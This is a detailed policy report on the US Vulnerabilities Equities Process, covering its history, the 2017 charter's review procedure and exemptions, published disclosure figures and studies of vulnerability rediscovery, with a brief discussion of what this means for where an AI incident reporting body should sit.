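# The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the risk that a security agency would withhold knowledge of AI flaws

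## Why governments both fix and exploit software flaws

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the United States government's procedure for deciding what to do when one of its agencies finds a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The government can tell the maker, who can then repair the flaw, or keep it secret and use it to break into the computers of foreign governments, criminals and other targets. Officials drew up the procedure between 2008 and 2010, kept its existence secret until 2014 and published a revised version in 2017. Critics have long argued that it favours secrecy. Their argument now applies to artificial intelligence too, because a public body that gathered reports of weaknesses in AI models would hold similar knowledge, which could be used for both repair and attack.

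A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not want. For example, an office router's login page might fail to check the length of the password a visitor types. A long enough string of characters overflows the memory reserved for the password and gives whoever typed it control of the router, without the real password. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability, such as this string of characters or a small program that sends it. As long as neither the maker nor the public knows about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The software update that adds the missing check is a patch.

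A researcher who finds such a flaw will usually tell the maker privately, agree on a period for the repair, and publish the details only afterwards. This is called coordinated disclosure. Researchers wait because publication shows the flaw to attackers as well as owners. The wait may last a few days or several months (Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, gives makers 90 days). Once the patch is out, every router whose owner installs it is safe from that exploit, including any router that a spy agency was monitoring.

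### The NSA's two missions

Some staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) would welcome that patch, and others would regret it. In 2008 the NSA listed two national missions: information assurance (protecting information systems that matter to national security) and foreign signals intelligence (intercepting other countries' communications). The wording has since changed, but NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* still pairs signals intelligence with cybersecurity, and adds that the agency enables "computer network operations". An agency that both protects computer systems and breaks into them is a dual-mission agency.

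For decades the two jobs seldom conflicted. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, writes that the Soviet Union ran its own communications technology, so American codebreakers could attack it without exposing any American company. The internet ended that separation, because friend and foe now buy similar or identical products. The same faulty router might be used in a ministry in Tehran and a hospital in Ohio. Both can install a patch if the NSA tells the maker about the flaw, but if it says nothing, both stay open to the NSA and to anyone else who finds the flaw. The security technologist Bruce Schneier describes this as a fundamental tension between attack and defence in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, published on Schneier on Security.

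The United States and Israel designed the Stuxnet program to sabotage the centrifuges that enriched uranium for Iran. According to the journalist Kim Zetter, quoted in a post by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), Stuxnet spread with the help of five zero-day exploits in 2009 and 2010. One of them used a flaw in Windows that left millions of machines around the world open to attack until Microsoft patched it.

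Officials call an agency's stake in the decision to disclose or withhold a flaw an "equity", which gives the process its name. Healey groups the departments roughly by their interests. The Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement all have units that use flaws, while Commerce, Treasury and Energy look after sectors of the economy that need them fixed. The Department of Homeland Security mostly favors defense, but it also has law enforcement agencies, so its interests can conflict.

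### The process from 2008 to 2017

The government had exploited software flaws since at least the 1990s, long before it had a government-wide rule for handling them. In the early 2000s the NSA developed a procedure for weighing intelligence gained against intelligence lost, and its director made the final decision. Michael Hayden, a former director, told Healey that the agency never took these decisions lightly, but conceded that it might have tended towards offence in earlier years.

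On 8 January 2008 President George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directive 54, an attempt to coordinate the government's work on cybersecurity. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question* (Polley, 2022) describes Titan Rain as background to the directive. Titan Rain was a series of intrusions into American and British government networks that investigators largely attributed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. One provision of the directive gave several departments 120 days to write a joint plan for using offensive capabilities to defend US information systems. According to Mozilla's *VEP History* (2017), the plan acknowledged that a newly found vulnerability could create a conflict between offensive and defensive missions, and recommended a process for resolving it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence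 agencies, then led a working group that included the CIA, the FBI and the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security.

The group's policy is dated 16 February 2010. The public first saw it in a heavily redacted copy, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015). According to the policy, individual departments had their own rules, but the government as a whole had none. The policy required every agency and contractor to submit newly discovered flaws that were not publicly known, and an interagency Equities Review Board would decide whether to share them. Flaws found before the policy took effect were exempt, although agencies were expected to volunteer the especially dangerous ones. The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, the defensive side of the agency, was to serve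 as secretariat and remain neutral and independent of the NSA's own equities.

Very little of this happened. A former member of the National Security Council staff told Healey that the process was dormant in the years after 2010 and that the NSA continued its internal review without formally including anyone else. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, gives a similar account in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. He says the NSA followed the policy internally for the flaws it found itself, but cases did not reach the National Security Council and the other agencies were not properly involved. Officials who later revived the process had some reason to describe the earlier years as idle, but their account also embarrasses their own administration, and one of Polley's interviewees likewise remembered the VEP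 as one of many things to restart. For about three years, then, the departments that were supposed to represent defence had no regular say in which flaws the NSA kept secret, despite having a place on the board.

This changed under outside pressure after newspapers began, in June 2013, to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had taken from the NSA. Obama appointed a review group, which recommended in December 2013 that National Security Council staff manage the process and that the government generally ensure zero-days are patched quickly. Under its proposal, an agency could briefly use a zero-day for high-priority intelligence, but only in rare cases and after senior officials from all the relevant departments had reviewed the request. Obama accepted the advice in January 2014. The new policy was classified, so the public learned of it only in pieces.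 At his confirmation hearing for NSA director that March, Vice Admiral Michael Rogers told senators that the default was to disclose flaws in products that the United States and its allies use.

#### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, news spread of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a software library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could use the flaw to steal the data that the encryption was meant to protect. Four days later Bloomberg reported, citing two unnamed people, that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had regularly used it to gather intelligence. Wittes (2014), in *NSA Knew About and Exploited Heartbleed---Unless it Didn't*, presented the report alongside the denials issued that evening. The NSA and the ODNI both said that the NSA had learned of Heartbleed only when a private-sector report made it public. The ODNI added that no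 other part of the government had known earlier, and that any agency that had found the flaw would have disclosed it.

The denials were on the record and categorical. Bloomberg's timeline would also have required the NSA to find the flaw within months of its appearance in the code in 2012. That is possible for an organisation that looks for such flaws full time, but two anonymous sources are weak evidence for it. The public could not check either account. To support its denial, the ODNI disclosed the existence of an interagency procedure, which it called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and described as biased towards disclosure unless there was "a clear national security or law enforcement need".

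On 28 April the White House followed with a post by its cybersecurity coordinator. Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, conceded that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would leave Americans unprotected, and wrote that disclosure usually makes sense for a country that depends on the internet as heavily as the United States does. He also gave the case for exceptions. Telling a maker about a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack, or that might reveal worse flaws already in the hands of hostile hackers. There were no hard and fast rules, he wrote, but he listed nine questions that he wanted answered when an agency asked to withhold a flaw:

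- How widely do core internet infrastructure, other critical infrastructure, the economy and national security systems rely on the vulnerable product?
- Does the flaw pose a significant risk if it goes unpatched?
- How much harm could a hostile state or a criminal group do with it?
- Would the government be likely to notice if someone else were using it?
- How badly does the government need the intelligence?
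- Could it get that intelligence another way?
- Could it use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it?
- How likely is someone else to discover the flaw?
- Can anyone patch the flaw or otherwise reduce the danger?

The post came with a change in leadership, as Daniel now chaired the review board at the National Security Council. The NSA still ran the secretariat but could no longer decide alone. Healey, whose team spent six months interviewing participants, estimates that the NSA probably kept dozens of zero-days a year before this change and that the whole government kept fewer than ten a year after it. If that is roughly right, taking the decision away from the agency that wanted to use the flaws made a large difference. But these are outside estimates, and there is no official count to check them against.

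#### The lawsuit and the 2017 charter

The policy was still secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation requested the records on 6 May 2014 and, according to its page on the case, sued the NSA and the ODNI on 1 July. The first documents released were meagre, and none appeared to be newer than 2010, even though the White House had spoken of a reinvigorated process.

In autumn 2015, while the case went on, the NSA tried to reassure the public by stating that it had historically disclosed 91 per cent of the vulnerabilities that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It gave no total, so the public could not tell how many flaws it had kept. The figure also didn't show when the agency disclosed them. Current and former officials told The Japan Times (2015) that the NSA often used a flaw for its own attacks before informing the maker.

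A much fuller text of the 2010 policy came out in January 2016. Until then the government had blacked out every reference to "offensive" use, arguing that even admitting to it would damage national security. EFF reported that the new copy acknowledged offensive use and that law enforcement might also want to exploit flaws. In *Supplemental Declaration of Jennifer L. Hudson*, Hudson (2016) explained for the ODNI that the government was still withholding some of the actions agencies take after identifying a flaw, the timelines, the identities of certain participants, and the handling of flaws in cryptography. Judge Richard Seeborg read the complete classified document in private and upheld those redactions in *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2016). He found no sign of bad faith in the government's earlier, broader redactions.

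The next month, the FBI exposed a gap in the process when it announced that it would not submit a flaw for review. It had paid a security firm to break into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters, and it said it did not know enough about how the method worked to submit the flaw. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. The leak of one of these tools, EternalBlue, made the VEP notorious in 2017.

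On 15 November 2017 the White House published a new charter for the process. It named the agencies on the board, which the government had refused to do in court, and gave priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity unless an agency could show an overriding reason to withhold a flaw. In an accompanying statement (reproduced in Sauter 2017, *Document*), the Trump administration's cybersecurity coordinator wrote that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since adversaries would keep collecting theirs. He thought withholding everything would be equally irresponsible, and promised annual reports. But the charter is a policy with no statute or executive order behind it, and Polley concludes that nobody can compel an agency to comply.

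### What an AI incident body would learn

An AI incident body is an organisation that receives reports of AI failures, misuse and model vulnerabilities and coordinates the response. Its staff would follow roughly the same steps for AI models as coordinated disclosure does for the router. They would confirm the report, alert the developer, warn other developers whose models may share the problem, and publish once it is safe.

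Some of the reports would concern a model vulnerability, a weakness in an AI model or its safeguards that lets someone make the model break its developer's rules. Others would concern a dangerous capability, something a model can do that could cause serious harm, such as attacking networks unaided. A developer can try to repair a vulnerability, but a dangerous capability need not be a defect and may call for restricted access or better defences elsewhere. The people who must build those defences need to know about the capability early.

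For this reason, it matters where a government puts the incident body. An intelligence agency might benefit from a weakness that stays open, whereas a standards institute or a consumer regulator gains nothing from it. If officials in a foreign ministry rely on a model, for example, a way around its safeguards could be valuable to the agency as long as the developer does not know about it. If the agency also ran the incident body, it could read a report of the flaw before the developer did, and the researcher who sent it in hoping for a fix might never find out why none came.

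## How the US process decides whether to disclose a flaw

The latest public version of the VEP is the U.S. Government's 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) notes that a newer, classified policy may exist. The 2017 charter sets a presumption that the government should disclose the flaws it discovers unless it has "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. On paper, an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret must therefore justify doing so.

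The charter applies to civilian staff, military personnel and contractors. It covers flaws in commercial products, open-source software, industrial control systems and software the government writes for itself.

### The board and its secretariat

Ten departments and agencies have permanent seats on the Equities Review Board: the Office of Management and Budget, the ODNI, the CIA, and the Departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part through Justice and the Secret Service through Homeland Security. The Defense seat covers US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, and both the protective and eavesdropping sides of the NSA.

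Healey's rough grouping puts four of the ten members on the side that uses flaws (Defense, Justice, the CIA and the ODNI) and three on the side that wants them fixed (Treasury, Energy and Commerce). Homeland Security is divided, and State and the Office of Management and Budget don't clearly belong to either side. If each member has one vote, which the charter doesn't specify, neither side can win alone. The membership still tilts towards secrecy, though less than some critics describe. Gaudion quotes two of them, Sharon Bradford Franklin and Andi Wilson, who call the participants "heavily slanted" towards intelligence and law enforcement.

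The Department of Health and Human Services has no permanent seat in the process, although hospitals are frequent victims of hacking. The Department of Transportation has no permanent seat either, and companies and the public have no representative at all. Another agency can join a case if it shows that it has a stake in the flaw, but Gaudion points out that the charter doesn't explain how an agency without a seat would learn about the case.

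A director on the National Security Council staff is responsible for making the process work. The charter gave this job to the president's cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent successor. The Trump administration abolished that post in 2018, and outsiders have had to guess who took over the job. In 2024 Gaudion thought it was probably the deputy national security adviser for cyber, while others suggested the National Cyber Director.

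The NSA is still the executive secretariat. It receives the submissions, circulates them, keeps the records and writes the annual report. The charter again requires it to be neutral in this role, but also places it under the authority of the Secretary of Defense. The director can move the job to another agency if that agency's head agrees, but Gaudion found no report that this had happened.

### From submission to release

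As an example of how a case proceeds, suppose an American company has sold several million of the routers with the missing check on the password field. Clinics, small banks and town water utilities across the United States use them, and so do the regional offices of a foreign defence ministry. NSA analysts discover the flaw and see that it would let them read the ministry's files.

To enter the process, a flaw must be newly discovered, meaning that the government learned of it after 16 February 2010, the date of the original policy. It must also not be publicly known, meaning that the product's maker is unaware of it and nobody has published it. The router flaw meets both conditions. As under the 2010 policy, agencies may submit older flaws but do not have to.

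On Monday 2 March the NSA submits the flaw to the secretariat, which is itself part of the NSA. The submission describes the flaw, lists the products that contain it and recommends either disclosing or withholding it. Here the analysts recommend withholding it. Under the charter, agencies need only submit flaws "as soon as is practicable", so the analysts have no fixed deadline while they study the flaw.

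The secretariat acknowledges the submission that day and has one business day, until Tuesday 3 March, to notify the other agencies. Each agency that claims an equity then has five business days, until Tuesday 10 March, to agree or disagree with the recommendation. Commerce and Homeland Security disagree, so the NSA's experts must hold talks with theirs within seven business days. If that period starts when the replies are due, it ends on Thursday 19 March.

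When the agencies agree, the board ratifies their recommendation. In this example they disagree, so they draw up options for the board, which meets monthly, or sooner in urgent cases. Suppose it meets on Wednesday 25 March. Under the charter, the board seeks a consensus and votes if it cannot reach one, but the charter does not specify the majority required. The result of the vote is preliminary, and any agency that claimed an equity has another five business days, until Wednesday 1 April, to contest it. Disputes go to the National Security Council's committees.

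If the board votes to disclose and nobody contests the decision, the NSA, as the agency that submitted the flaw, tells the maker about it within seven business days where possible. The target is therefore Friday 10 April, less than six weeks after the submission. The NSA is then expected to follow up so that the board can judge whether the maker has done enough. If the maker ignores the flaw or works too slowly, the government may try to reduce the danger in other ways.

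The timetable is fast for a process that involves ten agencies, but the charter sets no time limit for appeals. The flaw stays secret from its maker during any appeal, even an appeal against withholding it. Delay therefore helps whoever wants to use the flaw, and the public text has no rule against using it while the case is open.

If the board decides to withhold the router flaw, it must review the case every year until the government discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public or someone otherwise removes the danger. This improved on the 2010 policy, which, according to Healey, had no periodic review, so one decision could keep a flaw secret indefinitely. The 2017 charter also has an emergency rule, though it protects the clinics only if an agency notices the attack. An agency that discovers hackers exploiting a withheld flaw must report it immediately, and the other agencies must start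 discussing it by the next business day.

#### Options short of full disclosure

The board can also choose something between telling the maker everything and telling nobody. The charter lists four such options:

- The government can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.
- It can limit its own use of the flaw.
- It can inform other US agencies and allied governments in secret.
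- It can let the maker know by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

For the router, the board might let the NSA use the flaw only against the defence ministry, while Homeland Security advises clinics and utilities to block access to the login page from the internet. Those that followed the advice would be much safer. But millions of other owners would never hear it, and an alert attacker might wonder why the government was suddenly concerned about that page.

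### The considerations in Annex B

The charter's Annex B lists the questions that the agencies should consider. They fall into four groups.

The defensive group is the longest, with 16 entries. The first entries cover the threat: where people use the product, how many versions have the flaw, and whether attackers would want to exploit it. The next entries cover what access an attacker needs, whether the flaw alone is enough to do harm, and how likely others are to find it. Later entries cover the damage an attacker could do, how likely owners are to install a patch, and whether the government could detect an attack.

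A second group of seven entries covers intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. The agencies consider how useful the flaw has been to them, how useful it might become, and whether it gives them special access to hostile hackers or other high-priority targets. They also ask whether they could get the same benefit another way and whether disclosure would reveal how they gather intelligence.

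The commercial group contains one question, about the risk to the government's relations with industry if others learned that it knew about the flaw. The fourth group, on international partnerships, contains the same question about relations with other countries.

For the router, officials could make a reasonable argument on either side of nearly every question.

| Question | Case for disclosing | Case for withholding |
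|---|---|---|
| What access does an attacker need? | Many owners leave the login page open to the internet, so anyone can reach it. | Owners who follow the maker's instructions have already closed it. |
| How likely are others to find the flaw? | Researchers routinely test password fields with very long strings. | The overflow happens only with an unusual setting, and the NSA needed months to find it. |
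| Will enough owners install a patch? | Utilities and larger clinics would install it within weeks. | Most small offices never update their routers, and the patch would show attackers where the flaw is. |
| Could the government detect an attack? | An attack leaves few traces on so simple a device. | The NSA already watches the hackers most likely to try it. |
| Are there other ways to get the intelligence? | The NSA can already intercept the ministry's telephone calls. | The ministry never discusses its weapons purchases by telephone. |

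Some of these disagreements are about facts the experts could check, such as how many login pages are open to the internet. Others are about forecasts, such as whether a criminal group will find the flaw by December, which nobody knows in March. Even if the agencies agreed on both, they would still have to decide how many clinics they were willing to leave exposed for access to the ministry's files.

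The charter calls for that decision to use "repeatable techniques or methodologies" as far as possible, and mentions how common a product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. But it gives no weights, scores or formula, and no threshold above which the board must disclose. The presumption in favour of disclosure ought to settle close cases, but as Gaudion observes, the charter neither defines an overriding interest nor gives an example of one.

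Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft who now runs Luta Security, doubts that anyone could supply a reliable formula. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge how dangerous many flaws are. It may know how many of its own customers run the faulty code, but other companies build the same code into medical devices, banking machines and industrial equipment. She asks how the government could trace all of that if the maker cannot. The agencies might know how many of the routers were sold but not which other devices contain the same login software.

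Her objection applies to both sides, since a flaw's future value to an intelligence agency is also uncertain. But the two uncertainties would probably affect a meeting differently, because the NSA can name the ministry and describe the files it expects to read, while Commerce can only point to a large number of owners, most of whom will never be attacked.

Gaudion also argues that Annex B is biased because more of its considerations favour withholding than disclosure. A simple count does not support this, since the defensive considerations outnumber the operational ones by more than two to one. Several of the defensive questions can still support withholding, however, as the one about patches does for the router. A stronger complaint is that the one question on industry and the one on foreign partners are both about how much trouble the government would face if people learned what it knew.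 Neither covers harm to the maker, its customers or people in an allied country, and no question in the annex mentions privacy.

In August 2016, the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that exploited flaws in firewalls, which control what traffic may enter a network. Some of these flaws were in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which many American companies used. Healey concludes that the NSA should almost certainly have disclosed the flaws under President Obama's policy, though keeping them secret was probably not a direct violation. In his view, the best argument for keeping the Cisco flaw secret would have been a plan to watch for signs that others knew of it and to warn Cisco if they did.

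But he finds it understandable that the NSA kept two other flaws secret, because disclosing them would have done little for American security. One was in a Chinese-made firewall from TopSec, which few Americans used, and the other was in a Cisco model so old that the company would not repair it. The decision is harder for products like the invented router, which has many users at home and valuable targets abroad. All the tools in the 2016 release dated from 2013, before the White House took charge of the process, so they are poor evidence of how today's board would vote.

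### Flaws that never reach the board

The steps described so far apply only if an agency submits the flaw. Section 5.4 of the charter lets agencies keep some categories of flaws out of the review because of partner agreements or sensitive operations. The details are in Annex C, which is classified.

Partner agreements include contracts with companies and understandings with foreign governments. Suppose the NSA had bought the router flaw from a broker instead of finding it. A broker who hoped to sell the same flaw to other customers would want a non-disclosure agreement, because the flaw would lose most of its value once the maker issued a patch. That agreement could keep the flaw from reaching the board. An allied intelligence service that shared a flaw it was still using might insist on similar terms.

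Sources disagree about how far this exception reaches. Gaudion holds that the charter excludes all purchased flaws because it covers only those the government has discovered. Zero Day describes a narrower exemption, limited to purchases made under a non-disclosure agreement. Healey thought the earlier 2010 policy covered both flaws the government had found and flaws it had bought. The public text of the 2017 charter fits the narrower reading better, as it mentions non-disclosure agreements but has no general exception for purchases. In practice the difference may be small, because the seller has a strong incentive to demand such an agreement. The FBI's iPhone purchase, for close to $1.3 million, also shows that an agency can buy the use of a method without learning enough about the flaw to submit it.

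The charter does not define "sensitive operations". Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whom Gaudion quotes, calls this an exceptionally wide loophole because nearly every offensive use of a flaw is sensitive. An agency that read the phrase as broadly as he does could keep almost any flaw from the board. Annex C may well define the phrase more narrowly, but outsiders cannot check. Gaudion also asks whether the CIA, the FBI and the NSA all mean the same thing by it.

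The process has some internal control over exclusions. Each agency must keep a list of the flaws it has excluded and report them directly to the chair of the board, and all the members learn how many each agency has excluded. Commerce could notice if the NSA's total doubled, but it would not know if one of those flaws was in a router that American clinics used, so it could not argue for a repair.

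The charter also excludes some weaknesses that it does not treat as vulnerabilities, such as a device that its owner has misconfigured, a legitimate feature that an attacker misuses, and a product designed without any security. These exclusions make sense for a process whose main remedy is a patch, although such weaknesses may be just as useful to an attacker.

Finally, an agency might fail to submit a flaw. Gaudion found no guidance in the public charter on how agencies should identify flaws that meet the threshold, and no penalty for withholding one. The board can review only the flaws its members submit, and the agencies that search hardest for flaws are also the ones that use them.

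### Reports from researchers and incident response

Section 5.4 also contains an exemption that favors disclosure. If the government learns of a flaw from security researchers or while responding to an incident, and the flaw is meant for rapid disclosure, the board does not review it. The report can go straight to the maker without giving the NSA or the CIA a chance to argue for withholding it.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks, relies on this rule. It runs a service that receives reports of flaws, contacts the makers and coordinates publication. Gaudion quotes its policy that reports collected this way are not subject to a decision by the VEP's participants, even though CISA takes part in the VEP. If an independent researcher found the router flaw and reported it to CISA, the agency could alert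 the maker the same day.

The exemption is probably the most important sentence in the charter for someone deciding whether to report a flaw to the government. A researcher who feared that the government would use a reported flaw in attacks might go directly to the maker, publish the flaw without warning or sell it. The exemption gives CISA a basis for promising that other agencies will not vote on whether to disclose the flaw. An AI incident body would need to make a similar promise to the people who report to it.

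The protection depends on an intention to disclose rapidly, but the charter does not specify whose intention counts or what "rapidly" means. The protection also exempts the report from the board's decision without forbidding other agencies to see it. Another section requires agencies to "appropriately safeguard" information about flaws that outsiders have found, but that phrase does not clearly rule out sharing the information within the government. If the NSA learned of the router flaw from CISA's files, the exemption alone would not stop it from using the flaw until the patch came out.

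### What the public can check

For years the government reported its disclosures only as percentages. The NSA's 2015 figure of 91 per cent referred to its own internal review. Officials later made a similar claim for the VEP as a whole. According to a Congressional Research Service report that Gaudion cites, an NSA director testified that the government disclosed around 93 per cent of the flaws it identified.

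The 93 per cent figure again came without a total, so it could mean that seven flaws out of 100 submitted stayed secret, or 70 out of 1,000. The figure also treats all flaws alike, so an agency could disclose dozens of minor ones, keep secret the few that give access to the most valuable targets, and still report a high rate. Flaws excluded under section 5.4 would presumably not be counted.

Congress has tried to obtain better numbers. After bills to write the whole process into law failed, it settled for a reporting duty in section 6720 of Public Law 116-92, the defence authorisation act of December 2019. The provision is now section 3316a of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Every year the Director of National Intelligence must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a classified report with three kinds of figures:

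- the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review in the previous year
- how many of those the government disclosed to makers or the public
- the number excluded under section 5.4, by category

With the first two figures, the committees can work out how many of the year's submissions the government withheld or had not yet decided on. The public cannot, because the report's unclassified appendix need only contain the number of flaws disclosed and the number of those known to have been patched. In March 2022 Congress also required the government to publish each appendix.

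The same law required the Director to explain, in an unclassified report, which official in each intelligence agency decides what to submit and how. The report would answer some of Gaudion's questions about the exceptions, but Gaudion could find no published copy. The reporting requirement covers only the intelligence agencies, and the reports go only to the intelligence committees, so members of Congress who oversee commerce or health may never see them.

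#### The fiscal 2023 figures

Only one unclassified appendix to the annual VEP reports appears to be public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* covers the year to 30 September 2023. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, published it as the Biden administration was ending. It cites the reporting law as section 6270, a misprint for 6720.

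The government disclosed 39 flaws that year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws it was reconsidering from earlier years. According to Zero Day, this means the board had voted at least once to keep each of the ten secret. The yearly review therefore does sometimes lead to release. The appendix does not show how long the government had kept the ten flaws secret or why it changed its mind. It may have discovered that someone else was exploiting them, or they may no longer have been useful.

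Moussouris reasons that, because the board considers risk to the public among other things, its members must have decided at every earlier review of the ten flaws that the risk had not grown enough for the government to stop using them. She is right that each renewal was a decision to leave owners of the affected products exposed for longer. Whether those decisions were wrong depends on what the government learned in the meantime and whether anyone else found the flaws, and neither is public.

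The number of flaws that makers had patched was unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This is odd, because under the charter, the agency that discloses a flaw is supposed to follow up so that the board can judge the maker's response, and the statute calls for the number known to have been patched. Either the agencies are not following up as they should, or nobody adds up the results. Without that number, the public can't tell how much the 39 disclosures improved security.

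The appendix also omits how many flaws the agencies submitted and how many the government kept. If the board disclosed at least 90 per cent of new submissions, the 29 disclosures would imply at most about 32 submissions, with no more than about three withheld. At that rate, the ten older flaws would have taken more than three years to accumulate, yet all were released in one year. This could happen if the board had just cleared out an old stock. It could also be that the board used to keep more flaws, that the 90 per cent figure no longer held, or that officials included flaws disclosed after a later review in that figure. The total number of submissions would help to narrow down these explanations.

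Zero Day reports that the requirement goes back to 2018, so the Director should have produced appendices for other years too. Before the 2023 figures came out, Gaudion searched several years of official intelligence reports and found no appendix. The Director's office does not appear to have published one for any later year. With a single year's figures, nobody outside the government can tell whether disclosure is rising or falling.

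#### Estimates of the stockpile

There is no official count of withheld flaws, so outsiders can only estimate the number. In 2016 Healey estimated that there were dozens, while many experts were guessing hundreds or thousands. According to CyberScoop, he based his estimate on the NSA's published percentages, Daniel's 2014 post, former officials' remarks to journalists, and a leaked NSA budget that included $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities in 2013.

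The budget is the firmest of these, but it is consistent with very different totals. A timeline in Healey's own report equates $25.1 million with at least 100 to 625 flaws a year, which implies prices between about $40,000 and $250,000 each. The NSA would have bought only a few dozen if it paid an average of half a million dollars or more. The budget also predates the 2014 reforms, covers only one agency and leaves out flaws the NSA found itself.

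Healey's estimate that the government kept dozens of flaws rather than thousands is plausible, and because of his team's interviews it is still the most carefully researched one. But most of his evidence came from officials with an interest in a low number, and that evidence is now ten years old.

#### The dispute over secrecy

Wyden's office argues that the published figures omit what the public most needs to know about the decisions. An aide told Zero Day that the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how often the agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them, or how many final decisions follow an appeal. The office also said that the classified reports do not give the committees enough information for proper oversight. Publishing vote totals would reveal little about any particular flaw, and it would show whether Commerce and Homeland Security ever win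 a contested case.

The strongest part of the government's case is its explanation of why it must keep some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, the White House coordinator who released the charter, on the need to act against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go unnoticed. The charter similarly argues that exploiting a flaw is sometimes the only way to discover a larger intrusion. If the router let the NSA into a hostile hacking group's own network, for example, the agency might uncover attacks on hundreds of American companies. The charter also notes that the government did not create these flaws, and that attackers could still find others even if it disclosed every one it knew.

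Officials add that the agencies do more than choose whether to disclose a flaw. At his confirmation hearing in 2014, Rogers told senators that NSA experts document each flaw, ways to reduce the danger, and a proposal for disclosure. When the agency withholds a flaw, he said, it tries to protect American systems by other means. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) recall that NSA hackers found some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the makers to know.

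None of this explains why the totals must also stay secret. *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), from New America, a think tank that had long campaigned for reform, welcomed the charter's release but still called the process highly secretive. The one page of figures published since then has done little to change that. The White House could also change the policy without asking Congress. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the presumption, so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless someone gave a reason to disclose them. The 2019 law requires an intelligence agency to tell the intelligence committees within 30 days if it significantly changes how it decides what to submit, but does not require it to tell the public.

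There may also come to be more cases than the board can handle under the current procedure. The 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023 average about three per monthly board meeting, few enough for experts from several agencies to discuss each one. In September 2026 Healey and Daniel warned of an "AI-driven flood" of newly found flaws and argued that the process for retaining them has to change.

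## What it costs to keep a flaw secret

If the board lets the NSA keep the flaw secret from the router's maker, the clinics and water utilities stay safe only as long as nobody else types a very long string into the password field. Rediscovery happens when someone else independently finds a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. The NSA loses its access to the ministry if the maker finds the flaw, and criminals who find it can break into the clinics.

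### Flaws that "nobody but us" can use

The NSA has long tried to judge this risk by asking who else could exploit a flaw. When it concludes that no one else could, it classes the flaw as "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Hayden, the former director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that takes "four acres of Cray computers" (supercomputers) to exploit. He thinks the agency has no legal or ethical duty to get such a weakness fixed and may use it to protect Americans.

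The reasoning holds for a weakness that only a very rich agency can exploit, but anyone with a keyboard can exploit the router flaw. It also fails for a flaw bought from a broker, because the broker can sell it again. Even a real lead may not last. In a leaked 2012 memo, the NSA noted that other states were improving their skills. Someone who steals a finished exploit also doesn't need the skill to build one.

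For most flaws, then, officials need to estimate how likely rediscovery is. They had little public evidence until 2017, when two research teams published data and reached very different figures.

### Two studies of rediscovery

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study from the non-profit RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Agencies normally keep this kind of data to themselves. Some members of the group, which was given the cover name BUSBY, had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its collection is a reasonable stand-in for an agency's. For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart looked for signs that the underlying flaw had become public, such as a patch, a security bulletin or a post on a mailing list.

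By March 2016 about 40 per cent of the flaws were public, including a few that BUSBY had published itself. To calculate a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that checks its stock every 365 days and discards any flaws that have become public. In the median year, it would lose 5.76 per cent, which they round to 5.7. With a check every 90 days, it would lose 0.87 per cent each time.

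They also estimated how long an exploit lasts, using statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The 127 exploits with usable dates had an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, half lasted no more than about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

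Ablon and Bogart tested whether the length of a vulnerability's life depended on the type of error, the platform, the type of exploit or whether the source code was open. None made a statistically significant difference, though with so few exploits in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result is awkward for the review board, whose members must judge how likely others are to find a particular flaw.

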